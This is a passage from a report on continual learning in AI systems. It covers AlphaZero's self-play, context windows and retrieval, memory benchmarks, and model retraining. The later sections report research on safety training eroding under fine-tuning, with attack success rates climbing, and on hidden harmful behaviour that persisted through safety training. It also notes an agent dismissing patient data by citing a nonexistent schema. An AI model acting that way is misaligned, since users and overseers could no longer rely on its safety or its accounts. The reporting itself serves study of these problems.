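He adds that a million tokens cover only about 20 minutes of live video, but an assistant that understood someone's life would need to cover a month or two. At that rate, one month of 16-hour days would take about 1.4 billion tokens. This figure assumes that the system keeps every token, which Hassabis thinks it shouldn't do.

The Stanford conversation took place in May, though McDowell published it on 18 June. In it Jonathan Levin, the university's president, asks about Hassabis's remark "earlier this week" that we are in the foothills of the singularity. Semafor reported that Hassabis said this on stage at Google's developer conference, which opened on 19 May. At Stanford he said only that "we can see what extra things are needed" and that the leading laboratories were working on them. Levin didn't ask what they were, so Hassabis not naming continual learning doesn't suggest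 that he had stopped counting it among them.

He was becoming more optimistic, though. Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026) reported on 26 May that his forecast reflected growing confidence that the industry had found the right technical path, and he pointed to the progress of AI agents. By October he had moved his forecast closer still. 24matins' *Demis Hassabis prévoit l’arrivée de l’AGI dès 2028* (2026) covered that change and listed the remaining obstacles from his Y Combinator talk, starting with continual learning. None of this coverage attributes his optimism to progress on continual learning.

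### How AlphaZero learns from its own games

Hassabis cited AlphaZero at Davos as evidence that the problem can be solved. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, credits AlphaZero as the first program to be both general and strong, since one architecture mastered chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess). The textbook also notes that AlphaZero slightly outperformed its predecessor, AlphaGo Zero, at Go without using the symmetries of the board.

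AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search through possible moves. The network takes a position and produces two outputs. One is p, a probability for each legal move. The other is v, a forecast of the result for the player whose turn it is, from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. The network's weights, θ, start out random, so at first both outputs are worthless. The program then repeats a cycle:

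1. It searches. From the current position, it follows many lines of play on an internal board. At each step along a line it takes the move a with the highest value of Q(a) + k · p(a) · √N / (1 + N(a)). Here Q(a) is the average forecast from earlier lines through that move, N(a) is the number of those lines, N is the total for all moves, and k is a constant. The second part of the sum favours moves that the network likes and the search has hardly tried. When a line reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the program updates the averages for the moves that led there.
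2. It moves. The share of the search that each move received forms a new set of probabilities, π. The program picks its move according to π and then plays the other side in the same way.
3. It scores the game. The rules determine the result z, which is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. The program stores every position with its π and with z from the point of view of the player to move.
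4. It learns. Using the stored positions, the training program adjusts the weights by gradient steps to reduce the loss, and the next games use the new weights.

The loss for one position is

(z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term is the squared error of the forecast. The second sums, over all moves, the search's probability times the negative logarithm of the network's probability, and it is smallest when p equals π. The third is a small constant c times the sum of the squared weights. It discourages large weights, which makes the network less likely to fit chance features of particular games.

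Suppose a position has two legal moves, A and B. The network gives A 60% and B 40%, and forecasts a result of 0.2. In the search, a quarter of the lines start with A and three quarters with B. The player then wins, which counts as 1. The first term of the loss is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64, and the second is −(0.25 ln 0.6 + 0.75 ln 0.4), or about 0.81. Without the last term, the loss is 1.45. If training moved the network to 25% for A, 75% for B and a forecast of 0.6, the loss would fall to 0.16 + 0.56 = 0.72.

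The cycle works because looking ahead usually finds better moves than the network's first guess. Training the network to match the search therefore improves it, which in turn makes the next search better. This is a form of distillation, with the search as teacher and the network as student.

Much of what AlphaZero discovers is stored in its network's weights. In chess it examined about 80,000 positions a second, according to *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), while Stockfish, a leading conventional program, examined 70 million. AlphaZero could examine so few because its network had learned, without any human games, which positions were worth examining.

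### Why games are easier

In the Y Combinator talk, Hassabis said a problem suits these methods when it has a vast number of possible combinations, a clear objective, and either enough data or a simulator that can generate it. Board games meet all three conditions, but the June year-end correction described earlier meets almost none.

A chess program has a perfect simulator, because the rules determine which position follows each move. It can try a terrible move on its internal board without affecting the real game. To predict how a client would react to a wrong tax deadline, an AI assistant needs a model of the client, and that model may be wrong.

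A game's score is also beyond dispute, whereas a chat often has no score. A user who says nothing may be satisfied or may have given up. Even with a clear score, learning can take a long time to start. Hassabis told the Stanford audience that when DeepMind first tried to train a program to play the video game Pong from the pixels on the screen, it didn't win a single point for what felt like six months, though he said it may have been two. Soon after winning its first point, the program began winning games.

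Fixed rules make it easier for a program to retain what it has learned. A bishop moves the same way in the ten-millionth game as in the first, so nothing the program learned about bishops goes out of date. But a firm can change its financial year-end, and then the system has to replace that fact without losing related ones.

Finally, AlphaZero can generate as much data as its computing power allows. This removes the restriction that defines the classical continual learning problem, which is that the developer has little or no access to earlier data. If AlphaZero's play in some opening gets worse, it can play that opening another thousand times. A program that learns from a user can't regenerate a fact the user mentions only once, such as the year-end.

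### Is AlphaZero a continual learner?

During training, the program does learn continually in one respect. Its weights keep changing in response to its own experience over millions of games, and on the whole it gets stronger. Its opponent also changes, because it plays against itself. This resembles the Berkeley group's case of an environment that an agent's own actions alter.

But AlphaZero doesn't meet the older definition of continual learning, which is learning one task after another. DeepMind trained a separate network for each game. The three networks shared an architecture and a learning method, but none of them learned chess, then learned shogi, and was then tested on chess again. AlphaZero therefore provides no evidence about catastrophic forgetting between tasks, which is much of what makes continual learning hard for language models.

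AlphaZero also did not learn "out in the wild", as Hassabis wants foundation models to do. Its weights were frozen when it played matches against other programs. It searched afresh in each position, but a loss in one game did not change the network for the next. DeepMind chose to freeze the weights and could have continued training, because every match ends with a reliable score. Conversations between a language model and its users have no comparable score to train on.

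At Davos, after mentioning "the learn-from-scratch versions of AlphaGo", Hassabis said that AlphaGo Zero "also learned on top of the knowledge it already had". That remark needs correcting, or at least interpreting, because AlphaGo Zero started from random weights and learned by self-play, so it had no earlier knowledge of Go to build on. He may have meant that each round of self-play built on the rounds before, which is true of any network in training. Or he may have been thinking of the original AlphaGo, which first learned from databases of human games and then improved by playing against itself.

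The original AlphaGo is the closer parallel to what Hassabis wants now. Like AlphaGo, a language model starts with a large stock of human knowledge and would have to add its own experience. AlphaGo shows that a network can do this in one game whose outcome can be scored exactly. But AlphaGo knew only Go, so it had no other knowledge to preserve as it learned.

Hassabis asked at Davos whether researchers could blend these methods with foundation models, which they have already done to some extent. He told Tan that the "thinking" modes of today's leading models, in which a model reasons at length before it answers, revive ideas that AlphaGo pioneered, and that Google DeepMind was revisiting others, including tree search. Developers use reinforcement learning to train such models on problems with checkable answers, but this training happens before release, and the weights are still frozen when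 users get them.

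## What AI products do instead: context windows, retrieval and saved notes

A released model's weights stay fixed, so an assistant that seems to remember its user relies on the text it gives the model. Before every reply, the product's software assembles this text from the developer's standing instructions, the conversation so far, passages it has looked up and notes from earlier conversations. The model retains none of the text after it replies.

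### How far a long window goes

The simplest kind of memory comes from staying in the same conversation. If the accountant who mentioned the June year-end on Monday continued that conversation on Tuesday, the correction would still be in the context window.

If the accountant and the assistant exchange 10,000 tokens each working day, or about 7,500 English words, they fill a one-million-token window in 100 working days, or roughly five months. On day 101 the software has to drop or shorten something. If it drops the oldest text first, the correction from the first Monday goes first. An agent that reads contracts or computer code would fill the window much sooner, since a single long document can take up 10,000 tokens.

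Cost becomes a problem well before day 100, because the software resends the whole history with each question. With 20 questions a day, the model reads about 200,000 tokens on the first day and 20 million on the hundredth. At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, that costs $2 on the first day, $200 on the last, and about $10,000 over all 100 days.

Providers lower this bill through caching. They store the model's intermediate results for the unchanged beginning of a text and charge less to reuse them. Even with caching, computation grows faster than the length of the text. In a standard transformer, the design behind most large language models, each layer compares every token with all the tokens before it. A text of n tokens needs about n²/2 comparisons per layer, which is 50 million for one day's conversation and 500 billion for a full window, a text 100 times longer that needs 10,000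 times as many comparisons. Many newer designs reduce computation by skipping some comparisons, but they may skip ones that matter.

A model can also overlook what is in its window. A test called GraphWalks fills the window with a network of points that have random names and links between them. One version asks for every point that lies a given number of steps from a starting point, and the other asks only which points link directly to it. Anthropic (2026) published these scores in its system card, a report on safety and capabilities, for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same weights:

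| Model | Several steps, 256,000 tokens | Several steps, 1 million | Direct links, 256,000 tokens | Direct links, 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 91.1 | 79.4 | 99.96 | 97.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 85.9 | 68.1 | 99.3 | 83.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 73.7 | 45.4 | 90.1 | 58.5 |

The score, called F1, is out of 100 and falls when the model lists wrong points or misses right ones. Every model did worse with more text, but the strongest model's score fell the least. It found direct links almost perfectly even at a million tokens, though following a chain of links was still harder. Looking up the June year-end is like finding a direct link. Working out a tax deadline is more like following a chain, because it may mean combining the year-end with an extension that the tax office granted in one message and the accountant withdrew in another.

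When a window fills up, the software can have the model summarize the conversation and continue from the summary. Developers call this compaction. In a web research test, Anthropic triggered compaction at 200,000 tokens, which let Mythos 5 work through up to ten million tokens on one question, ten times what its window holds. Mythos 5 scored 88%. But research on one question is a favourable case because the summary has a known purpose. In a conversation that lasts months, nobody can tell which details will matter later. Tablan cites work by Zahn and Chana in which compaction lost 60% of the facts and silently dropped some of the agent's rules.

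### Retrieval, and Google's Personal Intelligence

Instead of sending the model everything, the software can search a store of text and send only what looks relevant. This is retrieval-augmented generation, and it usually goes as follows:

1. The software divides the stored documents into passages and builds an index of them.
2. When a question arrives, the software or the model itself writes a search query.
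3. A search program scores the passages against the query and picks the best few.
4. The software copies those passages into the window, and the model answers with them in view.

The third step selects what the model receives. Keyword methods such as BM25, a standard formula in search engines, add points for each query word a passage contains. Rare words count for more. In a store of N documents, a word that occurs in n of them is worth roughly ln(N/n). With 700 documents, a word found in seven is worth about 4.6, and one found in half of them about 0.7. These methods can miss relevant passages that share no words with the query. In the running example, a note that "the firm closes its books in June" scores zero for a request for "tax deadlines".

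Vector search is meant to match texts by meaning. An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, and developers train it so that related texts get similar lists. The similarity score is usually the cosine of the angle between two lists a and b, (a · b)/(‖a‖‖b‖), which is 1 when they point the same way. Real lists have hundreds of numbers or more, but this example uses two. The request is (0.8, 0.6), the note about June is (0.6, 0.8) and a note about steak is (0.8, −0.6). The June note scores 0.96 and the steak note 0.28, so the search returns the June note, even though that note shares no words with the request.

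Similarity is only a proxy for relevance. The firm's merger with a competitor in March might change every deadline, even if a note about it doesn't resemble the request.

Google's Personal Intelligence applies the same principle to a user's own emails and photos, which often far exceed Gemini 3's million-token window. If they came to 100 million tokens, the window could hold at most 1% of them at a time. When a user asks which hotel they used in Lisbon, the software has to find one booking confirmation among perhaps 50,000 emails so that the model can read the answer from it. If the user asks again next week, the software has to find the same email again, because the model's weights haven't changed.

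This explains why Hassabis, talking to Kantrowitz, called the product only "baby steps". Still, looking things up has advantages over changing the model's weights. A new email is available as soon as Google indexes it, the software can show which email an answer came from, and it can't retrieve an email that has been deleted.

Retrieval works less well for preferences, which people rarely state in full. The steakhouse suggestion described earlier could have had several causes, each needing a different fix. The software may never have saved the user's remark about steak, or may have saved it but not found it when the user asked about dinner. Or the remark may have been in the context window but outweighed by a dozen emailed receipts from steakhouses (for a partner's meals, say).

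### Notes from earlier conversations

Software can search an email archive because it already exists, but a remark in a chat is lost unless the product saves it. In products with saved memories, the model picks out points that seem worth keeping, and the software stores them as short notes. When a new conversation begins, the software copies the notes into the context window, or searches for the relevant ones if there are too many.

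Coding agents also rely on instruction files. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, reads a file named AGENTS.md, in which a team can explain, for instance, how to run its tests. *SWE-Bench-CL and the Continual Learning Gap* (2026), a practitioner's blog post, recommends using this file together with the notes that Codex generates automatically. It suggests having people review AGENTS.md every quarter and keeping the generated notes for 90 days. It also advises replacing the default compaction instructions, which favour brevity, with ones that preserve software design decisions. These habits are sensible, but someone has to maintain them, and with quarterly reviews an outdated line could mislead the agent for three months.

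Background jobs take over some of this upkeep. Tablan and two colleagues describe how this works in Spark, a memory service made by their employer, The Memory Company. Agents send Spark short statements called insights, each with a title and the question a later agent would probably ask when it needed that insight. One program rejects malicious or worthless contributions. Another finds duplicates and adds them to the existing insight as further evidence. Others run continuously, deleting insights that have lost their value, reconciling those that conflict and writing new ones that generalize over a group. Such a program might turn three notes about clients whose year-end an agent got wrong into the insight "ask for the year-end before calculating any deadline".

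It might also write "firms close their books in June" if that happened to be true of all three clients. A false note can do more damage than a missing one, because a model with no note may ask or look the answer up, and a false note gives it a reason not to. *Grounding Agent Memory* (2026) proposes a safeguard for agents in companies. The program that curates the notes gets read-only access to the company's systems so it can check a lesson before storing it, while the agent that does the work gets no new powers. In the example, the curating program could look up each firm's registered year-end.

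Checking a note when it is saved won't catch a fact that changes later. Suppose the firm moves its year-end from June to March. If nobody tells the assistant, the old note stays in the store and looks as reliable as before. Even if someone does, the store may hold both notes, and a search could return either. A date on each note would let the model prefer the newer one, provided the search returns both.

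### ACE and GEPA

Researchers have developed systematic learning methods based on writing notes. Two prominent ones, ACE and GEPA, improve a text that is added to the context window for every task, without changing the model's weights. The descriptions here are based on the Berkeley group's comparison, *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning*.

ACE, short for agentic context engineering, maintains a playbook of separate entries. After a task, the model reviews what happened and decides which entries to add, keep or drop. After the mistake about the year-end, the edits might be:

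- keep "check the client's name against the company register";
- drop "assume that firms close their books in December";
- add "look up the year-end before calculating a tax deadline".

The software applies these edits and leaves the rest of the playbook unchanged. If the model instead rewrote the whole playbook after each task, the text would tend to become shorter and more general, which researchers call brevity bias, and a single careless rewrite could erase most of the accumulated detail, which they call context collapse. According to the Berkeley group, ACE's developers showed that editing entry by entry helps prevent both problems.

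GEPA works on the system prompt, the standing instructions at the top of the window, and treats each revision as an experiment:

1. The model attempts some tasks with the current prompt.
2. It reads through the attempts and explains in words what went wrong.
3. It writes a changed prompt, which GEPA calls a mutation, meant to prevent those failures.
4. The software scores the new prompt on a small set of validation tasks.
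5. The best-scoring prompts go forward to the next round.

Say the original prompt solves 12 of 20 validation tasks. Several failures came from assuming a calendar year, so the model adds an instruction to check the year-end first. The new prompt solves 15, and the software keeps it. Another mutation solves 11, and the software discards it.

The written reflection indicates how to change the prompt, much as the gradient indicates how to change the weights in ordinary training. It can be far more efficient, because one clear failure may be enough to produce a usable rule, whereas a gradient step moves the weights only slightly. But a validation score based on 20 tasks is very noisy. Two equally good prompts could easily score 12 and 15 by chance, so GEPA may keep an instruction that does nothing, or one that happens to suit those 20 tasks.

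Both methods adapted quickly in the Berkeley group's tests, but they lost much of their gains when the next kind of task arrived. *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (Wang, 2026) reports a related result from Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks for agents. Successive rounds of optimization built on one another only when the process included regression control, which guards against changes that break what already worked. Learning new tasks without losing old ones is therefore still a problem when the model's weights are frozen.

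### What an agent learned at a simulated bank

Tablan and colleagues' July 2026 study of frozen models measured how much an agent can gain from notes about its own work. The agent acted as a customer-service representative at a simulated bank, and a separate model, GPT-5.2, played the customers. The bank's rules were spread over about 700 policy documents, which the agent could search by keyword. The agent succeeded at a task if the bank's database ended up exactly as it should, which left little room for dispute about the score.

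There were 97 tasks, and the agent attempted each of them four times, completing a full round of all 97 before starting the next. The researchers compared three conditions:

- **No memory.** The agent could search the policy documents but retained nothing between attempts.
- **Verdicts.** After each conversation the agent learned only whether it had succeeded, and wrote a note for Spark with that in mind.
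- **Corrections.** After a failure the agent also received the correct sequence of actions, once, and wrote a rule based on it.

They ran all three conditions with Mistral Large, a model with public weights, but left out the verdicts condition for the stronger Claude Sonnet 5 to save money. In a further experiment, each model used the finished notes that the other had written from corrections, but couldn't add to them.

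| Model | Memory | Average success rate | Tasks solved at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | None | 6.4% | 13 of 97 |
| Mistral Large | Notes from verdicts | 10.3% | 16 of 97 |
| Mistral Large | Notes from corrections | 17.0% | 32 of 97 |
| Mistral Large | Sonnet 5's notes | 28.9% | 51 of 97 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | None | 24.8% | 40 of 97 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Notes from corrections | 39.7% | 62 of 97 |
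| Claude Sonnet 5 | Mistral Large's notes | 31.4% | 46 of 97 |

These are large improvements for a method that changes no weights. The notes also helped when they were passed between models. Sonnet 5, the stronger model, gained from rules that Mistral Large had written, and Mistral Large did much better with Sonnet 5's notes than with its own. Learning stored in the models' weights would be harder to transfer.

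The study is weaker evidence of how well the agent can learn from experience in general, because the agent faced the same 97 tasks every time. Tablan and colleagues argue that the notes weren't merely stored answers, because the agent wrote general rules of the form "when this happens, do that", the simulated customers behaved a little differently each time, and a different model could use the rules. These points show that the notes were more than transcripts, but not that they helped with new problems, and the study contains evidence that they didn't. In the first round, the store already held lessons from most of the earlier tasks when the later ones began, yet the agents with memory did about as well as those without. The researchers suspect that the tasks had too little in common for lessons to carry over.

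Even on familiar tasks, a correction often did not lead to success on the next attempt. By the fourth round, the agent had received the correct actions for nearly every task it was still failing, but Mistral Large solved only 23 of the 97 tasks in that round, and Sonnet 5 solved 48. This is partly because the tasks are hard even with the right information. In the benchmark's own tests, the best models succeeded only about 40% of the time with the crucial documents already in the context window. Mistral Large was also unreliable. After solving a task with the help of corrections, it solved the same task in the next round only 65% of the time.

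The feedback was also better than a real bank could provide, because every verdict and correction was accurate and arrived immediately. The researchers ran each condition once. They work for the company that makes the memory system, though they released their data and code.

### When later tasks build on earlier ones

Lessons from one task can help with another only if the tasks share something. In *AGENTCL*, Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) therefore arranged tasks in coding, research and language reasoning so that parts of earlier solutions would be useful later. For example, an early coding task might involve a function that reads dates, which a later task needs for a calendar. They compared these arrangements with ordinary sequences, which were not designed to make anything reusable. All the systems they tested kept their memories outside the weights, including their own,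 MemProbe, which stores past interactions, insights and skills and filters out unreliable experience.

Differences between good and bad memory designs barely showed on the ordinary sequences but were much clearer on the planned ones. On ordinary sequences and on tasks held back for testing, memory often gave little benefit and sometimes made the agent worse. A memory system can therefore look useless because the test gave it nothing to reuse, or look good because a developer arranged the tasks to suit it. Real work presumably falls somewhere in between. In *ContinualSkillBench* (2026), agents write reusable skills as they go through five series of 100 subtasks. It likewise found that working through a series in order generally helped, but that the gains varied greatly by model and subject.

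*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) has six series of tasks built around hidden patterns that a model could not know from its training. In one, an agent answers 40 questions about a database of product reviews with cryptic table names, where prices are in cents for electronics and in dollars for everything else. The agent may make up to 15 exploratory queries per question, and its reward is the fraction it leaves unused. As it learns how the database works, it should need fewer queries. Halfway through, a migration renames the tables and reformats some columns, so part of what the agent has learned becomes wrong.

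To separate learning from general ability, the researchers ran every system twice, once with its accumulated history and once with a reset before each question. The normalized gain is

(reward with history − reward without) / (highest possible reward − reward without)

If an agent needs nine queries when it starts fresh, its reward is 0.4. If it needs six with its history, the reward is 0.6. The highest possible reward is 1, so experience has closed 0.2 of the 0.6 gap between the agent's fresh-start reward and a perfect score, a gain of 33%.

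The leaderboard on Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* page covers 12 systems, of which these are ten:

| Memory method | Model | Gain | Reward | Cost of a full run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole history in the window | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 24.1% | 19.6% | $30 |
| Claude Code, with compaction | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 24.1% | 18.5% | $39 |
| Notepad | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2% | 13.2% | $32 |
| Whole history in the window | Claude Opus 4.7 | 19.5% | 18.3% | $50 |
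| Mem0 | GPT-5.4 | 22.4% | 14.8% | $18 |
| Whole history in the window | GPT-5.4 | 18.9% | 18.9% | $18 |
| Notepad | GPT-5.4 | 15.6% | 10.4% | $14 |
| Codex, with compaction | GPT-5.4 | 12.0% | 5.7% | $27 |
| ACE | GPT-5.4 | 7.7% | 6.6% | $63 |
| Whole history in the window | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.6% | −7.6% | $15 |

The reward column is relative to GPT-5.4 without any memory, so a negative figure means the system did worse than that baseline. The notepad is text that the model itself updates at every turn. Mem0 extracts memories automatically and, in these tests, retrieved the ten most relevant at each step.

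Every system gained less than a quarter of what was available. Asawa and colleagues stress that simply keeping the whole history did better than dedicated memory systems. The difference is clear for the notepad and ACE, and ACE cost more than any other system. It's less clear for Mem0, which had a higher gain but a lower reward than the plain history with the same model at the same cost. The margins of error are wide. In the June paper, where the figures differ somewhat, GPT-5.4 with its whole history gained 20.1%, plus or minus 9.1 points.

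The test also suits the plain history because even the longest series has only 120 items. The agent's past mostly fits in the window, so the software doesn't have to discard any of it. The comparison doesn't cover the accountant's day 101, when it is no longer possible to keep everything. In an August talk, Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* (2026), project leader Parth Asawa wondered whether the plain history would get worse over hundreds or thousands of tasks.

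Asawa also gave examples of agents failing to learn from experience. One agent predicted sales of bed frames in New York and learned that its figure was too high. It lowered the figure, but when that proved too low, it went back to the original instead of choosing something in between. Another dismissed relevant patient data as belonging to "a different study schema", though no such schema existed. Saved notes may make such failures worse. Asawa tentatively suggested that once an agent has written something down, it may rely on the note too much to revise it when new information arrives. Across the benchmark, agents often persisted in early mistakes even after feedback that their answers were wrong.

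All these results are for models that are no longer the best available. The newest on the leaderboard is Claude Opus 4.7, from April 2026. Snorkel AI lists Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra on some of its other benchmarks, but not this one. Newer models may well make better use of their history, as they do on GraphWalks. General ability doesn't reliably predict this, however, since Opus 4.7 gained less than the smaller Sonnet 4.6. Asawa expects methods that don't change the weights to keep improving for another year or two, but thinks that in the long run real continual learning will come from changing them.

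## Periodic retraining, and why companies release models that do not change

Notes and retrieval keep an AI product current by changing what a frozen model reads. The other way is to replace the model. The developer gathers newer data, trains a new version, tests it and moves users to it. Users are then working with a different set of weights, though it may seem to them that their assistant has learned something.

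Replacing a model with a newly trained one works well for public facts. For instance, training data that includes text from autumn 2026 will contain many statements that Koray Kavukcuoglu runs Google DeepMind. But replacement doesn't help an accountant whose firm closes its books in June, because that fact probably isn't in any training data.

### Knowledge cutoffs and release dates

A model's knowledge cutoff is the date its training data ends. Training and testing take time after that, so every model is already out of date when it is released.

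| Model | Released | Knowledge cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | January 2026 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 21 July 2026 | March 2026 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 13 August 2026 | March 2026, but January 2025 in some domains |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1 September 2026 | June 2026 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 2 September 2026 | March 2026, but January 2025 in some domains |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | 30 April 2026 |

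The Claude dates come from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* and Anthropic's page for Fable 5. The Gemini cutoffs come from Google DeepMind's model cards for *Gemini 3.6 Flash*, *Gemini 3.7 Flash* and *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026). The Gemini release dates are the dates of those cards, as listed in Google DeepMind's *Model cards*. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives that model's cutoff, and the directory LLM Reference gives its announcement date.

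These models' knowledge was two to five months out of date at release. None of them could have learned about Kavukcuoglu's appointment from its training data, although four came out after Google announced it in August.

A newer version doesn't always have newer knowledge. The three Gemini Flash models came out within six weeks and share a March cutoff. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives a January 2026 cutoff for Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. Fable 5.2 is newer than Fable 5.1, but Anthropic's *Models overview* gives it the same June 2026 cutoff. Going by the dates on endoflife.date, releases were about three weeks apart for Gemini Flash, and about eleven weeks passed between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. But developers often release a version because it is better at coding or office work, so these intervals are a poor guide to how often they update the models'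 knowledge.

The two later Flash models have a split cutoff. The whole Gemini 3 family has a January 2025 cutoff, so Google DeepMind may have added recent data on some subjects to an older base.

### Starting again, or training a little further

The most thorough way to update a model is to train a new one from random weights on all the old and new data. Behrouz and colleagues accept that this works but consider it too expensive to do often. For a model of a given size, the cost of training is roughly proportional to the number of tokens. If a developer trained a model on 15 trillion tokens and has since collected 100 billion more, starting again would mean paying to train on all 15.1 trillion tokens just to add the new 100 billion.

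Continued pretraining is much cheaper. The developer takes the existing weights and resumes predicting the next token, usually on a mixture of new text and a sample of the old. The loss becomes

L = α × (loss on new text) + (1 − α) × (loss on old text)

where α is the share of new text. With α at one half, the developer trains on 100 billion new tokens and 100 billion old ones, which costs about a seventy-fifth as much as starting again. A higher α makes the update cheaper still but puts more of the model's earlier knowledge at risk of catastrophic forgetting. Behrouz and colleagues warn that this risk grows when a developer updates the same weights again and again.

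Text added late in training can have an outsized effect. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) tested synthetic text meant to make a model better or worse aligned. Adding this text near the end of training shifted the base model's alignment more than spreading it throughout, and one variant received it only in the final 1%. The pattern was less clear after post-training, the later stage that teaches a model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Models trained on the favourable text throughout then gave misaligned answers 13.2% of the time, against 15.2% for those that received it only at the end. A short update can therefore teach a model a lot, but it can also change how the model behaves.

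### Tests apply to one set of weights

Companies could keep training a model after release, but they promise customers that it won't change. Anthropic guarantees in *Model IDs and versioning* that the weights behind a name such as claude-opus-5 never change, and that any update gets a new name. The model's behaviour can still vary slightly, because Anthropic may alter the software around it, such as its safety classifiers. Anthropic has also committed to preserving the weights of retired models for as long as the company exists.

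Customers have good reason to want models that do not change, since even a better model can break a working system. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* warns that GPT-6 Astra is more likely than earlier models to stop and ask a question, and more sensitive to instructions in files such as AGENTS.md. An accounting firm that runs a job overnight might find it unfinished in the morning because the new model had stopped to ask a question. OpenAI advises customers moving from one of its older models to compare the two on their own workflows, which they would have to repeat every day if the model changed every night.

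The developer also has to test again. Google DeepMind reran its automated safety tests on Gemini 3.8 Flash three weeks after 3.7 Flash. The result for English text improved by 0.4 percentage points, while the result across other languages worsened by 5.4. Staff reviewed the failures by hand and judged nearly all of them false alarms or not serious.

However, Google DeepMind did not repeat every test for 3.8 Flash. It had tested 3.7 Flash for dangerous capabilities, found that 3.8 Flash had no meaningful new ones, and concluded that the earlier result still held. So a test result can also cover a similar model, provided somebody checks that the two are similar enough. A continually learning model would need that check after every update, so the check would have to use few resources.

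*RADE* (2026) proposes one. After each update, the operator gives the old and new versions the same fixed set of requests, sorts the outcomes into types such as answering, declining or passing the request to a person, and computes

D = probability that the two versions produce different types of outcome

If 30 of 2,000 requests have a different outcome, D is 1.5%, and someone should review those 30. The measure is deliberately narrow, so if an update made a model wrongly state that every firm closes its books in June, D would be zero because the model would still be answering. *RADE* therefore recommends also scoring the answers for correctness.

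Small changes are also hard to tell from chance. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a misalignment rate that rises from 0.4% to 0.9% after fine-tuning. On a 1,000-question test, that would be nine bad answers instead of four, which could easily be luck.

### Does safety training survive an update?

Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) found in *Unforgotten Safety* that later training often changes a model's safety behaviour, so safety tests need to be repeated after it. They trained LLaMA2-7B, a small open model, on 10,000 examples that taught it to refuse harmful requests and to answer harmless ones that looked harmful. Then they fine-tuned it on an unrelated task and measured the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that drew a harmful reply.

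After fine-tuning on 5,000 harmless school maths problems, the rate was 66.0%. It was 46.4% after training on Python programming, but only 6.2% after training on sorting film reviews into positive and negative, so the damage depends heavily on what the model learns next. The fine-tuning trained a rank-8 LoRA adapter and left the original weights unchanged.

Alssum and colleagues then repeated the maths training with a method called dark experience replay. It stores a few hundred of the old safety prompts with the raw scores (z) that the safe model gave to each possible token, and adds a penalty to the loss when the new scores f(x) drift away:

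loss = loss on the new task + λ × ‖f(x) − z‖²

With 250 stored prompts, the attack success rate was 0.5%. Accuracy on maths problems was 22.0%, compared with 24.8% without the penalty. In a harder version of the experiment, described below, the protected model refused 14.4% of harmless requests that looked suspicious, while the unprotected one refused 1.3%.

Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, report an even steeper fall in safety. A safety-trained version of Mistral-7B gave harmful answers to 0.06% of harmful prompts, and to 75.4% after further training on ordinary, harmless instructions. Their technique for making safety training last reduced this only to 71.3%. Unlike Alssum and colleagues, they did not replay safety examples during the later training, which may explain much of the difference, although the models and tests also differ.

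This erosion evidently depends on how the model acquired its safety behaviour. In an experiment in *Safety Pretraining* (2025), harmless maths training nearly quadrupled the attack success rate of standard models but barely raised it in models whose developers had built safety in during pretraining. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) suggests that the erosion is a structural property of fine-tuning rather than the result of bad data, but the experiment makes that claim look too strong.

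All of these experiments used small models. A company that releases a new version every few weeks can repeat its safety training each time, but continuous learning leaves no pause for this. Later training also does not reliably remove unwanted behaviour. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026), a survey, cites an earlier study in which hidden harmful behaviour persisted through safety training, and recommends testing safety separately from ability after every update.

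### In-Cell Learning and the loss of certification

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2026) argue in *In-Cell Learning* that the main drawback of learning after release is "loss of certification" rather than computing time. A released model gradually accumulates a benchmark report, a safety review, customers' integration tests and perhaps an outside auditor's approval, all of which refer to one exact file. Fine-tuning produces a different file, so this work has to be repeated.

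Their solution uses a side effect of compression. Many models come in a 4-bit form, which stores each weight as one of 16 codes, plus a scale shared by a block of weights. Multiplying the scale by the level that the code stands for gives an approximate weight. Because of rounding, all values within an interval, which the paper calls a cell, share the same code.

For a simplified example, suppose the available values are 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on. Every weight between 0.05 and 0.15 rounds to 0.1. If training moves a weight from 0.1 to 0.13, the model computes something different, but rounding the weight again gives back the code in the original file. Liu and colleagues make sure that training can't leave the cell by writing each table of weights as

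W = Ŵ + M × tanh(s · BAᵀ)

Here Ŵ holds the values in the released file, and M holds the distance from each value to the nearer edge of its cell, minus a small safety margin. A and B are thin tables like those in a LoRA adapter, and s is a constant. Because tanh always lies between −1 and 1, no weight can move further than its distance in M, whatever the training data. The update is a separate file, and deleting it restores the released model exactly.

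The cells had a surprising amount of room. In published versions of the open models Qwen3 and Gemma, the method stored 83–99% of a collection of real facts. On a set of questions about obscure subjects, models updated with the method answered 78–88% of those the released models had got wrong. The codes were unchanged after every update, except for one weight out of 1.4 billion in each of two long sequences.

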